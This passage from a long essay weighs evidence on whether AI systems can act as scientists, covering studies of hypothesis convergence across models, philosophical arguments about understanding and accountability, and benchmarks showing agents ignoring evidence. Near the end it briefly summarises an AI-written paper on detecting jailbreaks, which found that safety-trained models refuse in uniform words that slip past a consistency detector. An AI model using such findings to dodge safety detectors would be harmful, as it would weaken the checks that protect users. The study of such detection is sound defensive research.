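Ten identical hypotheses score 1, and ten with no similarity score 10. Partly similar hypotheses score in between, so two with a similarity of 0.7 score about 1.5.

The results for new hypotheses were as follows.

| Measure | Materials | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two answers from one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity across models from one company | 0.66 | 0.71 |
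| Similarity across companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Distinct ideas among ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas among one answer each from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Distinct ideas among ten answers about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

On the baseline task, the similarity between answers from different companies' models was 0.77 for materials and 0.81 for biology. Answers became only slightly more varied when the models had room to vary. By this count, a laboratory that asked ten models for ideas instead of one model ten times would gain less than one extra idea. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, converged as much as the others.

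### How much the experiment shows

The experiment uses the method of an earlier paper, which claimed that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that paper in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, and their main objection applies here too. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, so an embedding model will give them a high similarity score even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues used the same embedding model as Bisht and colleagues to compare pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was still 0.70 to 0.72.

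If ten hypotheses all had a similarity of 0.71 to one another, their Vendi score would be about 3.2, close to the models' score of 3.6, even if a scientist would call every one of them different. Neither measure can be used to confirm the other, because both are calculated from the same table of similarities. Schaeffer's team worked mostly with short everyday prompts, so the floor for scientific hypotheses could be lower. Even so, a score of 3.6 doesn't show that ten models had only three or four ideas.

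Schaeffer and colleagues still found some convergence under their stricter comparison. In the original Hivemind data, pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The researchers conclude that the effect is smaller than it had looked, but leave open whether it should be called a hivemind.

The prompt in the hypothesis experiment may also have made the models' answers more similar, because it called for one hypothesis grounded in a gap or open question identified in the paper. If a paper lists three open questions, a good answer will probably address one of them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, for example by telling the model to avoid the answer most models would give, spread the answers out considerably by embedding measures but did not significantly increase the number of separate ideas.

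The experiment's main weakness is that Bisht and colleagues collected no hypotheses from human scientists reading the same papers, so their figures can't show that models vary less than scientists do. The design also can't isolate preference optimisation as the cause of the convergence, because all 12 models had been trained further after learning to predict text, and none was compared with its own earlier version. The models had also been trained on much of the same literature, which could help explain the convergence. Bisht and colleagues claim only that the convergence is consistent with their explanation.

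### Comparisons with people

In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 25 language models and 73 social scientists to predict which features of academic papers, such as the share of female authors, go with discussing racial or gender inequality, and to write a theory explaining why. The human theories were on average 2.2 times as far apart as the models'. A clustering program that looked for dense groups of similar theories put between 92 and 100 per cent of the models' theories into one group, but at most 31.5 per cent of the human theories.

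On the simplest predictions about race, the average person and the average model were about equally accurate, scoring 0.411 and 0.416 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pooling everyone's predictions raised the human score to 0.584 but the models' only to 0.475, because the people's mistakes were more varied and tended to cancel out. On a harder task about how pairs of features combine, individual models did much better than individual people, scoring 0.400 against 0.128. So a single model may well be a better theorist than a single scholar on a problem like this, but a community of models gains less from pooling its predictions than a community of scholars does.

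In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers in natural science and machine learning and identified the four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to each. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed an idea. Another model sorted every idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it used.

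Connecting separate lines of work was the aim of 12.1 per cent of the human papers, compared with 47.1 to 64.2 per cent of the models' ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5.1 per cent of the human papers and 22.5 to 38.7 per cent of the models' ideas. The human researchers more often explained or measured something, or looked for ways a method could fail.

The difference between the models and the human researchers is large, but the study's set-up tends to widen it. Chen and colleagues gave the models a handful of papers and told them to find research gaps across them, which is close to asking them to connect the papers. The human researchers had years of other reading to draw on, and perhaps a strange unpublished result. Still, the study detects a lack of variety that ordinary tests of AI ideas miss. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists,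 points out that a thousand ideas could each look new when scored alone and still be variations on a few templates.

### What a scaffold can add

Many systems use several copies of a model to propose, criticise and rank ideas. Bisht and colleagues argue that this does not make up for a narrow starting point, because critics and rankings only choose among ideas the model has already produced and do not make neglected ideas more likely. They also cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which the choice of model affected success far more than the scaffold did.

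Reordering a list of answers can bring a rare hypothesis to the top if the list is long enough to include it. A hypothesis with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up in any one answer has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 answers. But if training had made it 55 times rarer, as in the earlier illustration, the system would need about 165,000 answers for the same chance. It would also have to recognise the hypothesis, and a critic built from the same kind of model is likely to share the biases that made it rare.

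Scaffolds can also change what a model is likely to propose, as well as sort its proposals. The AI Scientist shows its model the earlier ideas in the archive so that the next one will differ, and an agent connected to a laboratory receives measurements that were in no model's training data. The hypothesis experiment tested neither, because it used models without scaffolds that answered the same prompt afresh each time. The claim that scaffolds can't widen the range of ideas is therefore plausible for systems that only criticise and rank, but much weaker for systems that feed in new results.

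### Fixed weights and hunches

A different objection concerns how much a model can learn from new results. In *I don't think we are close to “AI scientists”*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues that current agents can't develop hunches from their own experiments.

Lee starts with a small test, using an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012 about a theft of maple syrup. When he pasted five paragraphs into ChatGPT, it could not identify the author. With four more paragraphs, it confidently named him but could not give a specific reason. He takes this as a sign that models, like people, have implicit knowledge that they can use but can't explain.

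People keep adding to that stock as they work. A language model acquires nearly all of its stock before its weights are fixed, and on a long project an agent has to work from summaries and saved files. Lee compares this to an office that hires a new temporary worker every week, each of whom leaves careful notes for the next. That might work for a receptionist, but it would be a poor way to run a research project, because the notes won't include half-formed ideas that nobody can yet put into words.

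Lee considers the reply that a model can read in seconds what takes a person hours, and go through hundreds of rounds of notes in the time a person takes for one. He grants that this will take agents further than the comparison suggests. He still concludes, based on what he calls a hunch, that original insight will require people for at least the next few years.

The maple-syrup test shows that a model can learn a writer's style in training, but leaves open whether it can learn one later. One could test this by putting several essays by an unknown writer into the context window and asking the model to pick out another by the same person. Models can often pick up a pattern from examples in the window without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The chemistry projects relied on something like it. GPT-5.4 used the results of one round of reactions to plan the next,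 and after chemists had found the cause of the October failure, Gemini and Maria planned a far more successful second round.

But learning in context may not work the way a scientist's learning does. In the study by Li and colleagues, people and models made predictions, saw the real results, and could then revise their theories. The models revised theirs more than the people did, but by about the same amount whether they had been badly wrong or nearly right. People who had been badly wrong revised more than people who had been nearly right. Each model could see its earlier answer, but the researchers speculate that the models were writing a new theory for a longer prompt rather than adjusting a belief.

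Better notes help with part of the problem. Bisht and colleagues mention Kosmos, an AI scientist whose developers credit a shared, structured record with keeping its work coherent over 200 agent runs. Such a record can preserve a hypothesis and the evidence for it, but not a suspicion that no agent wrote down.

But an agent's files can hold more than words. An agent could train a small statistical model on its own experiments and save the weights, which would capture patterns that nobody could state. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) did something similar without an agent. They trained a model on one laboratory's unpublished failures, and the conditions it recommended for making new vanadium compounds worked more often than those chosen by experienced chemists. Within that narrow kind of chemistry, the model was a reasonable substitute for a chemist's intuition.

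Developers could also update the main model's weights as a project goes on, which is called continual learning. The reaction study by Toniato and colleagues suggests that a few hundred examples can improve a specialised model. It doesn't show that a general-purpose model could learn from a month of mixed results, some of them wrong, without losing other abilities. Lee has good reason to say that fixed weights and written notes lose something, but it is still unclear to what extent science depends on what they lose. A good first step would be to compare an agent that retrains on its own experiments with one that only keeps notes.

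### Learning from verifiers

Developers now train models against verifiers as well as on published text and human ratings, so much of this case rests on an out-of-date description of how models are made. A model trained against a verifier does more than imitate a corpus, because it learns from its own failed attempts, which nobody has to publish first. Verifiers also don't favor the consensus, since they reward a strange proof as much as a familiar one if both are valid.

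Training against a verifier can make a model's answers less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tracks two versions of a model. In one, training against a verifier on school mathematics removed 37 per cent of the original variety, as the model settled on the method that most often gave the right answer. In the other, the same training stage made answers on most tasks more varied, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

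Bisht and colleagues mainly answer that a laboratory isn't a verifier in this sense, because its results are slow and partial and need interpreting. To measure an electrolyte's conductivity, for instance, researchers pass an alternating current through a sample at many frequencies. The resulting curve combines the effects of the material itself, the boundaries between its grains, and its contact with the electrodes, so a low reading could mean a bad material or a badly prepared sample. A program that turned the reading into a score would sometimes give a good idea a low score because of a poor contact, and the model would wrongly learn that the idea was bad.

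*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that a significant result in one data set doesn't verify a scientific claim, whereas people can come to trust software by running it and fixing what breaks. An agent can also produce plausible analyses very quickly until one of them looks good.

The answer is stronger in some fields than in others. Making and testing a new electrolyte may take months, which is too slow for training that needs thousands of attempts. A robotic laboratory like Maria's is fast enough to supply a lot of training data, but its results still have to be interpreted. In October, a verifier that only counted successes would have scored the first round near zero, and training on that score would have steered the model away from an idea that turned out to work.

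## The case that being a scientist takes more than a model can have

Developers may one day train models on failed experiments, update their weights during a project and connect them to fast laboratories. Some critics still wouldn't call the result a scientist, however good its work was. They think that a scientist has to belong to a community, understand her work, have goals of her own or answer for her claims, and that a language model can't do these things.

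Any of these conditions is probably too strict if it would exclude a human researcher who works alone. If an AI could eventually meet a condition, the argument based on it applies only to today's models or institutions and leaves open whether future systems could count as scientists.

### Knowing what to ignore

The sociologist Harry Collins spent 45 years among the physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. He sent some of them a paper by a physics professor who disputed that detectors like theirs could pick up the waves. One of them praised its clear text and figures and said the author knew how to write a scientific paper. They still chose not to study it further.

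Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, list the reasons physicists dismissed one paper. The physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, and the same small circle seemed to write and cite the journal's papers. Something about the style put them off. The paper also looked like one more attack on relativity, and physicists had stopped taking those seriously. Collins adds that physicists learn during their training what to pay attention to.

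He and Thorne, a computer scientist, draw an argument from this case:

1. A new idea reaches a field before anyone has written much about it, so experts have to decide whether it deserves attention with little text to go on.
2. They learn to make such decisions by talking with other experts in small, closed groups.
3. Language models learn from text and have no access to those conversations.
4. So a model can copy these judgements only after people have written them down.

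The early history of the TEA laser, a type of carbon dioxide laser, shows what a researcher can miss by relying on documents. Builders who worked from circuit diagrams naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above an electrode, which kept one of the leads short. They could do this without knowing that a short lead helped because it has low inductance, an explanation that became widely known only later.

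Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call hypernormal science. They think that in fields such as molecular biology, researchers agree so fully on assumptions and methods that progress consists mostly of solving set puzzles, and that machines could do valuable work there, even at the research front. Adam's search for yeast genes would easily fit this description.

In April 2025, Collins and Thorne also tested models on a new version of the Monty Hall problem, set after an apocalypse. In the original, one of three boxes hides a car and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks a box, the host opens a different one to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles her chance of winning the car if she switches to the remaining box. All 20 models on their panel, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended switching for the new version. The ten people whose answers they counted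 all considered that a survivor might rather have a goat. Collins and Thorne conclude that models repeat published solutions and will handle this version too once people have written about it.

The comparison favours the humans somewhat. Fourteen people replied, and Collins and Thorne left out four of them, including two who answered only yes or no and so did not mention the goats' value. Developers have replaced the models several times since. The puzzle also tests common sense more than scientific judgement, and Collins and Thorne report no attempt to show a model the fringe paper itself. Researchers could test that judgement fairly easily by giving models and specialists a mix of fringe and mainstream papers, all too recent for anyone to have discussed, and comparing their choices.

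A model might do quite well, because a program can look up some of the information the physicists relied on, such as an author's publication record. Collins and Thorne reply that physicists wouldn't want to replace their judgement with such statistics, because that would shut out every radical idea. But the physicists had themselves relied on the author's obscurity, and one admitted that this risked missing "an unknown Einstein".

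The argument counts against someone who has learned physics entirely from books. It doesn't exclude a physicist who trains in the usual way and then works alone, though her sense of the field will slowly go out of date. Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a model that handles speech among gravitational-wave physicists, where it could pick up understanding as Collins did. Like Collins, it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. Collins and Thorne worry about models learning from uncontrolled conversation, because expert groups normally filter what their members hear. So the argument doesn't rule out a model that experts train as they would a student.

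### Science as a conversation

*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is a debate between four groups of researchers, published in the journal PNAS. In it, the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West make a broader claim about community. They argue that science is a conversation, and that papers are messages scientists send one another to coordinate their search for understanding. A message needs someone who means something by it, and language models produce plausible sequences of words without meaning anything by them. They conclude that a model that writes papers is not taking part in science. Producing more papers would not change this, since papers are only a means to understanding.

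Bender's group was writing about models from 2023 and 2024, which did much less experimental work than today's agents. In the same debate, Eric Schulz and his colleagues reply that describing even those models as statistics about word forms oversimplified them, because developers train models further after they learn to predict text. This reply concerns what models can do, so Bender's group could accept it and still deny that a model means what it writes.

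It is less clear that every contribution to the conversation needs someone to mean it. GPT-5.4's hypothesis about Chan–Lam coupling led to reactions that chemists repeated by hand, and other chemists can build on them whatever the model meant. Thermometer readings enter the conversation too, and nobody calls a thermometer a scientist, but a thermometer doesn't propose what to measure next.

The isolated researcher is a harder case for this requirement. If someone worked out a new law of nature and never showed anyone her notebooks, she would have taken no part in the conversation, yet most people would say she had done science. Bender's group could answer that she learned from other people's papers and wrote in a language other scientists could read. That makes the requirement more reasonable, but also easier for a model to meet. The researcher would still differ from the model in that she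 meant something by her notes.

### Understanding as an achievement

The philosopher Michael Stuart thinks models lack a kind of understanding that scientists need. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, he distinguishes abilities from skills. Normal eyesight is an ability that a person does nothing to earn, whereas a doctor who can spot a tumour in an X-ray has a skill, because she learned it through deliberate practice and has some control over how she uses it. On Stuart's account, a person has pragmatic understanding of something if she has the skills to use it successfully for her goals and deserves credit for gaining those skills.

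This requirement of credit excludes machines. To be responsible for a skill, one has to be aware of the consequences of one's actions and have control over them, and Stuart argues that algorithms have neither. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has no awareness of what a protein is. He concludes that current and near-future algorithms can't have pragmatic understanding. He adds that grasping an explanation is often itself a skill, in which case they can't understand explanations either.

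Stuart assumes, without arguing for it, that algorithms lack awareness and control, which he describes as the majority view among philosophers of AI. His example of AlphaFold also fits this view more easily than an agent built on a language model would. Such an agent can describe what an experiment might do, compare several plans and choose one, and philosophers who disagree with Stuart could count this as a limited form of awareness and control. He also writes that skills can't be programmed, but a language model learns chemistry through training, much of which now consists of repeated attempts at problems. Stuart can still say that this isn't practice, because the model didn't set out to learn anything.

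The account also gives an odd result for people. Suppose a chemist woke up able to run reactions, explain failures and teach students as well as anyone in her department, though she had never practised any of these skills. By this account, she would have no pragmatic understanding of chemistry, because she had done nothing to earn the skills. Stuart could accept this, since he thinks of understanding as an achievement that deserves praise. But colleagues deciding whether to trust her next experiment would have little reason to care how she got her skills.

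A researcher working alone easily meets Stuart's condition, because she can practise by herself. A model can't meet it by joining a laboratory, but the laboratory can have pragmatic understanding as a group, with the model supplying abilities and the people supplying skills and responsibility. Stuart considers some ways AI might qualify on its own. Philosophers could drop the responsibility requirement, but then they might also have to say that calculators and telescopes qualify. They could combine many artificial agents that are each slightly responsible, but Stuart doubts that responsibility adds up, since no court would try a large group of babies as one adult. They could also look for machine versions of awareness and control, which he leaves to future research.

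### Goals of one's own

The most sweeping argument comes from biology. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that artificial "agents" are not agents and won't become agents as long as they are algorithms running on digital computers.

Jaeger uses "agent" to mean something that sets its own goals. Living things do this because they make themselves. A cell builds proteins and membranes, which maintain the conditions it needs to build more of them. Its first goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm runs on hardware it did not make and works towards targets that people set, even if indirectly through training. So its goals always come from outside, and a larger model or more data would not change that.

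Jaeger adds two other differences. Software and hardware are inseparable in a cell, because genes encode the enzymes that read the genes, whereas engineers design computers to keep the two apart. Organisms also live in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce and misleading, and they must first work out which problems matter. He thinks algorithms operate in a small world, where people have already defined the data and the rules.

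He writes about general intelligence, so a conclusion about scientists requires a further step. An automated scientist has to choose a question, and if that requires goals of its own, no algorithm can complete the cycle of inquiry without people.

It is doubtful that doing science requires a drive to stay alive. Jaeger counts bacteria as agents, so being an agent is not enough to make something a scientist. Showing that this drive is necessary for choosing good research questions would take another argument, since scientists regularly pursue goals set by a supervisor or funder. Jaeger can reply that a scientist's body maintains her motives and that she has something to lose if things go badly. These are real differences between her and a computer, but it's hard to name a step of scientific work that would be impossible without them.

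The claim about small worlds also looks weaker for agents with laboratories. Jaeger writes that nothing in an algorithm's world is hidden from it, but a language model can't generally read its own weights or look through its training data. The first round of the October chemistry project was spoiled by a problem that nobody had defined in advance, though it was chemists who identified it. People also built the instruments and put the results into a form the model could use, as Jaeger would expect.

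Any living person passes this test, however isolated. Jaeger accepts that programmers can simulate self-making systems, but he thinks a simulation can't reproduce everything an organism can do. If artificial general intelligence ever arrives, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory. Of these arguments, his most strongly rules out software, but it also depends most on a theory of life that supporters of AI scientists can reject.

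### Why models can't be authors

Journals have had to deal with a more practical question, whether a language model can be an author. Binz and colleagues report a general consensus among scientists that it can't, because nobody can hold a model accountable for a paper's accuracy and integrity. Science, Nature, PNAS and leading AI conferences have adopted policies that limit the use of models.

Authors get credit for a paper, but they also have to answer for it. If a figure is wrong, someone has to be able to explain it, correct it and bear the consequences. A model can't do all of this, so it can't be an author, even if it did most of the work. Marco Marelli and his co-authors, another group in the PNAS debate, point out that we can question a research assistant's reasoning, expect her to learn from her mistakes, and get to know her motives well enough to decide whether to trust her. They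 don't think we can do any of this with a language model.

A model can also become impossible to question because the company that supplies it changes it. While revising a paper, Schulz's group found that they could no longer reproduce their first results, probably for this reason. Human authors also die or leave science, but usually a co-author remains who knows what they did.

Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman think accountability requires having ultimate control over one's own actions and voluntarily submitting to a system that regulates them. At present, only humans do this. Treating an AI as accountable would therefore mean treating it as a person, which they think people should avoid. An AI scientist with the standing of a person might decide to study a different problem, or solve an important one and decline to explain the answer.

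None of this shows that a model can't do science. Marelli's group suggests that papers credit a model with a contribution but not authorship, much as the 2009 study credited Adam. Papers could describe the contribution using CRediT, an existing list of contributor roles. A company could also promise to answer for a model's papers, but then the company, not the model, would be accountable.

A scientist who works alone can sign her papers and answer for them. If she insisted on staying anonymous, journals might refuse to publish her work, but she would still be a scientist. So the rule on authorship concerns who may vouch for a claim in public, and institutions could change it even if the models stayed the same.

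### Discovery without understanding

The main reply to the arguments from understanding is that people can make discoveries without it. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, argue against a position they call cognitivism, which holds that a discoverer needs particular mental capacities. They find three such requirements in other philosophers' work:

- competence, meaning that the finding reflects the discoverer's command of the field;
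- meta-reflection, meaning that she has some insight into her own competence; and
- domain-general knowledge, meaning that she has a broad understanding of the field and applies it to the problem.

These requirements explain some cases well. In 2004, palaeontologists on Ellesmere Island in Arctic Canada found Tiktaalik, a fossil with features of both fish and land animals, after years of searching in rocks where they had reason to expect it. In 1974, farmers digging a well in China struck pieces of the Terracotta Army. Most people would say that only the palaeontologists made a scientific discovery.

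Duede and Friedman's counterexample is Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed a regular pattern in the recordings from a new radio telescope. She didn't know what it was and called it "scruff". She gathered more data and took it to her supervisor, and only later learned that she had found a pulsar, a new kind of astronomical object. Duede and Friedman argue that she met none of the three requirements when she noticed the signal, but that it would be absurd to deny that she discovered the pulsar.

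A cognitivist could reply that competence doesn't require being able to explain what one has found. Bell Burnell could not yet explain the signal, but she saw that it differed from everything else the telescope had recorded and knew to go back and collect more data, which already takes a good deal of competence in radio astronomy. Her example shows that a discoverer doesn't need to understand what she has found, but not that she can do without competence altogether.

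Duede and Friedman propose instead that a discovery is a success in dealing with a gap in knowledge. Bell Burnell revealed a gap, because astronomers had no explanation for the signal. The palaeontologists bridged a gap they already knew about. The farmers did neither, because they only struck the figures by accident, and archaeologists did the work that followed.

On this account AI systems can make discoveries, and Duede and Friedman think one already has. It found a new rule for online bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins as possible without knowing which items will come next. One standard rule, best-fit, puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least room. Researchers asked a language model called Codey, built on Google's PaLM 2 from 2023, to write new rules as short programs. Other software ran each program and scored it by how many bins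 it used, and the best programs went back to the model as examples to improve. After about a million rounds they had a rule that nobody had considered.

The new rule gives every bin with enough room a score, and then adjusts the score of the bin that best-fit would choose. If that bin's score is S, its free space is r and the item's size is s, the adjusted score is

S · s − (r − s)⁴.

The item then goes into the bin with the highest score. The last term subtracts 1 point if the item would leave one unit of space in the best-fit bin, but 10,000 points if it would leave ten. The rule therefore favours a very tight fit and otherwise tends to avoid leaving small gaps that no later item could fill.

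Duede and Friedman credit the AI system with discovering this rule because it bridged a known gap that, they say, the researchers couldn't have bridged alone. They don't credit a calculator with discoveries, since it only speeds up work that people could in principle do themselves. But people could in principle also have written and tested a million short programs, so the two cases may differ only in degree.

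Their treatment of the farmers raises a harder problem. The farmers' digging uncovered something that historians could not explain. Duede and Friedman call this an accident, not a success, but calling something a success usually implies that someone was trying to achieve it. In the bin-packing case, it was the researchers who wanted a better rule and wrote the test used to identify one. A cognitivist could therefore argue that the account still relies on someone's aims and competence, and that in this case they belonged to people.

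Duede and Friedman also consider whether a discoverer needs standing in the scientific community. Standing might mean having other scientists' trust, being able to give reasons for one's claims, or having the right credentials. They grant that AI systems usually lack it. But they imagine an outsider without standing who makes a correct finding that the community rejects, much as physicians rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that hand-washing prevented deadly infections after childbirth. The outsider would still have made a discovery. In their view, standing is a social convention that scientists could extend to AI, and they see few principled reasons to withhold it.

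Even if all of this is right, it doesn't make the system a scientist. Duede and Friedman say that crediting an AI with a discovery doesn't mean that it performs the role of a scientist or should win prizes. They also think the capacities it lacks are useful. When a discoverer can explain why a finding matters, for example, her colleagues can decide more easily whether to spend time on it. If machines make discoveries but can't explain why they matter, scientific institutions will need another way to sort the important results from the rest.

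### Collaborators or tools

Schulz's group argues, more modestly, that working with a language model is much like working with a research assistant or a doctoral student. Models make mistakes, plagiarise and invent things, but so do people, and scientists already have rules for dealing with that, such as checking collaborators' work and acknowledging their help. In September 2023, GPT-4 wrote the first draft of the group's contribution from meeting notes, at the group's request.

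Bender's group objects that people can take responsibility for their mistakes and learn from them, while a tool simply produces errors. The gap in learning is narrower now, since agents can use the results of one experiment to plan the next, but responsibility still lies with the human authors, as Schulz's group agrees. A doctoral student normally takes over responsibility for her own work at some point, and nobody in the debate describes how a model would do the same. The comparison with a student therefore supports calling a model a co-scientist, but not an independent scientist.

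The groups disagree most about who should choose the problems. Botvinick and Gershman want to reserve this choice for people, even if machines become better at it, because it depends on values that change over time. For instance, scientists no longer study homosexuality as a disorder and now place more limits on animal experiments. Botvinick and Gershman also want human understanding to remain a goal of basic science, so accurate predictions from a machine would not be enough. Schulz's group sees no need to hold a model back if it has a record of choosing fruitful topics and follows ethical and legal rules. Such a record would be evidence that the model chooses fruitful topics, but people would still have to decide whether they want it to set the direction of research.

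## Whether these systems follow the evidence

An investigation is worth little if the investigator ignores her own results. Researchers have looked for evidence uptake, which means using a result in later reasoning, and belief revision, which means changing one's confidence in a hypothesis because of evidence, including dropping it when a test refutes it. Adam's software did both by design, but a language-model agent may do neither.

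Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* gives an everyday example. A YouTuber asked ChatGPT what would happen if he held a pen level with both hands and let go of one end, and it predicted that the free end would swing down. On live video, he let go and easily held the pen level with one hand, then asked what had just happened. ChatGPT answered that the pen had rotated "exactly as expected". This one video shows that ChatGPT can ignore evidence, but not how often it does.

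### Eight kinds of problem

Ríos-García and colleagues measured how often agents fail in this way, using tasks from eight scientific domains and more than 25,000 runs. In four domains, the agent has to carry out a known kind of procedure correctly, such as simulating a material or operating an atomic force microscope. Three others require hypotheses about something hidden. The agent has to identify the ions in a solution, infer the layout of a resistor network from measurements between pairs of points, or work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, as DENDRAL did. The eighth domain, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls between these two groups.

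In the ion task, the agent works in a simulation of chemical equilibria instead of a laboratory. It can add reagents, heat the sample, look for a precipitate or do a flame test. The sample is limited, so the agent has to choose tests that distinguish between the remaining candidates. The hardest version has 15 or more possible ions, some of which react in similar ways.

The models were GPT-4o (August 2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Each ran in two simple scaffolds, one of which had the model write out its reasoning along with its tool calls. The best combinations of model and scaffold scored nearly perfectly on the guided versions of the simulation and surface-building tasks. On the broadest versions of the ion and spectrum tasks, even the best scored below 60 per cent.

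To find out what predicted success, the researchers gave each model a separate set of questions about each domain, some testing knowledge and some testing reasoning. They estimated ability from the answers with the formula

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They then used these abilities, along with the task and the scaffold, to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variance that the prediction explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for only 1.5 per cent.

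The last figure is little evidence about scaffolds in general, because the three models differed a great deal in ability while the two scaffolds were variations on the same loop. Neither scaffold kept a separate record of hypotheses or forced the model to test them. The researchers ran a stronger test of outside help by starting agents partway through a task, with steps copied from an earlier successful run. One or two good steps were enough to raise the success rate in domains with a known procedure, but for spectra, ions and synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. A scaffold that made them check each conclusion might still help.

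### Turning reasoning into a graph

To see how the agents reached their answers, the researchers also had a model label the steps in a sample of traces (the full records of runs) as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. The model then built a graph by drawing arrows between related steps, for example from a measurement to the hypothesis it contradicted. The graph contains a loop when an agent makes a guess, tests it and revises it, and is a straight line when the agent calls one tool after another without revisiting earlier steps.

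Searching the graphs for such patterns gave these results.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent obtained evidence and ignored it | 68% |
| Evidence prompted a hypothesis | 65% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| A refutation led the agent to revise a belief | 26% |
| Several independent tests bore on one hypothesis | 7% |

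In one trace, an agent looked up 20 possible structures for a molecule, including the right one, and then guessed without consulting the list. In another, the agent's proposed structure implied a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the structure anyway.

According to Science News, the researchers annotated 619 tasks and counted a task towards the 68 per cent if the agent ignored evidence at least once. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much evidence the agents ignored. An agent that ignored one result in ten, at random, would have about a 69 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹¹) of ignoring at least one of 11 results. The same figure could also come from an agent that used hardly any of its evidence.

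The 26 per cent is a share of all traces, including those in which no result contradicted the agent, as may happen when its first idea is right. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents changed their minds when they should have.

Agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of traces overall, with rates of 82 per cent in the procedural domains, 66 per cent in synthesis planning and 60 per cent in the hypothesis-driven domains. Ríos-García and colleagues take the similar patterns across domains as a sign that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the task, but the rate is lowest in the hypothesis-driven domains, where evidence matters most. The 60 per cent is a better guide to scientific reasoning than the overall rate, because a simulation program may print many routine messages that nobody needs to discuss. It is still high for tasks that consist largely of interpreting measurements.

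Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces, though it was also one of the models tested. On 25 traces that people also labelled, it agreed with them 95.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but 25 traces is a small sample. A written trace may also leave out some of what affected the answer, so a model that used a measurement without mentioning it would appear to have ignored evidence.

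The study's biggest gap is the lack of a human baseline. Its main analysis compares agents with an ideal of how scientists reason, not with chemists thinking aloud as they do the same tasks. Chemists, too, run tests whose results they never use. They would probably do better than the agents, but the study can't show by how much. Two of its authors also worked on the paper by Bisht and colleagues, which argues that current systems are built wrongly for science, so the study is not independent support for that argument.

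### One success in five, or five in five

An agent that sometimes reasons well may still be useful if someone can tell when it has. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem on each of five independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent, but the chance that all five succeed is only 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure applies when a proof checker can pick out the correct answer. A laboratory that wants to run the same kind of analysis every week without checking it should expect something closer to the 3 per cent over five weeks.

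Ríos-García and colleagues found that, for spectra and ions, the chance that every try would succeed fell below 5 per cent within four to six tries. If all the tasks were equally hard, a success rate of between 47 and 61 per cent per try would produce the same fall, since 0.47⁴ and 0.61⁶ are both about 0.05. The steep drop therefore mostly reflects a middling success rate combined with the requirement that every try succeed. But the agents must sometimes have failed at tasks that they could also solve. If they had always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest, the chance that every try would succeed would have stayed at 50 per cent however many tries they had.

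### Four attempts at a paper

A task with a known answer doesn't show how an agent handles results over a whole project. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to go from an idea to a machine-learning paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning and evaluation. Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the code and the text.

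Three of the attempts failed. The fourth started as a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, on the assumption that they would make the model's answers less consistent. This didn't work well in the first experiments, so the system investigated why. It found that models with strong safety training often refuse in much the same words, so their answers look consistent and the detector misses the attack. The resulting paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers rated it a borderline accept, while the third AI reviewer rated it a strong accept and found no significant weaknesses.

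Trehan and Chopra list six ways in which the agents went wrong:

- They fell back on what was common in their training data. One installed an old version of a software library, although its instructions told it to search for the latest.
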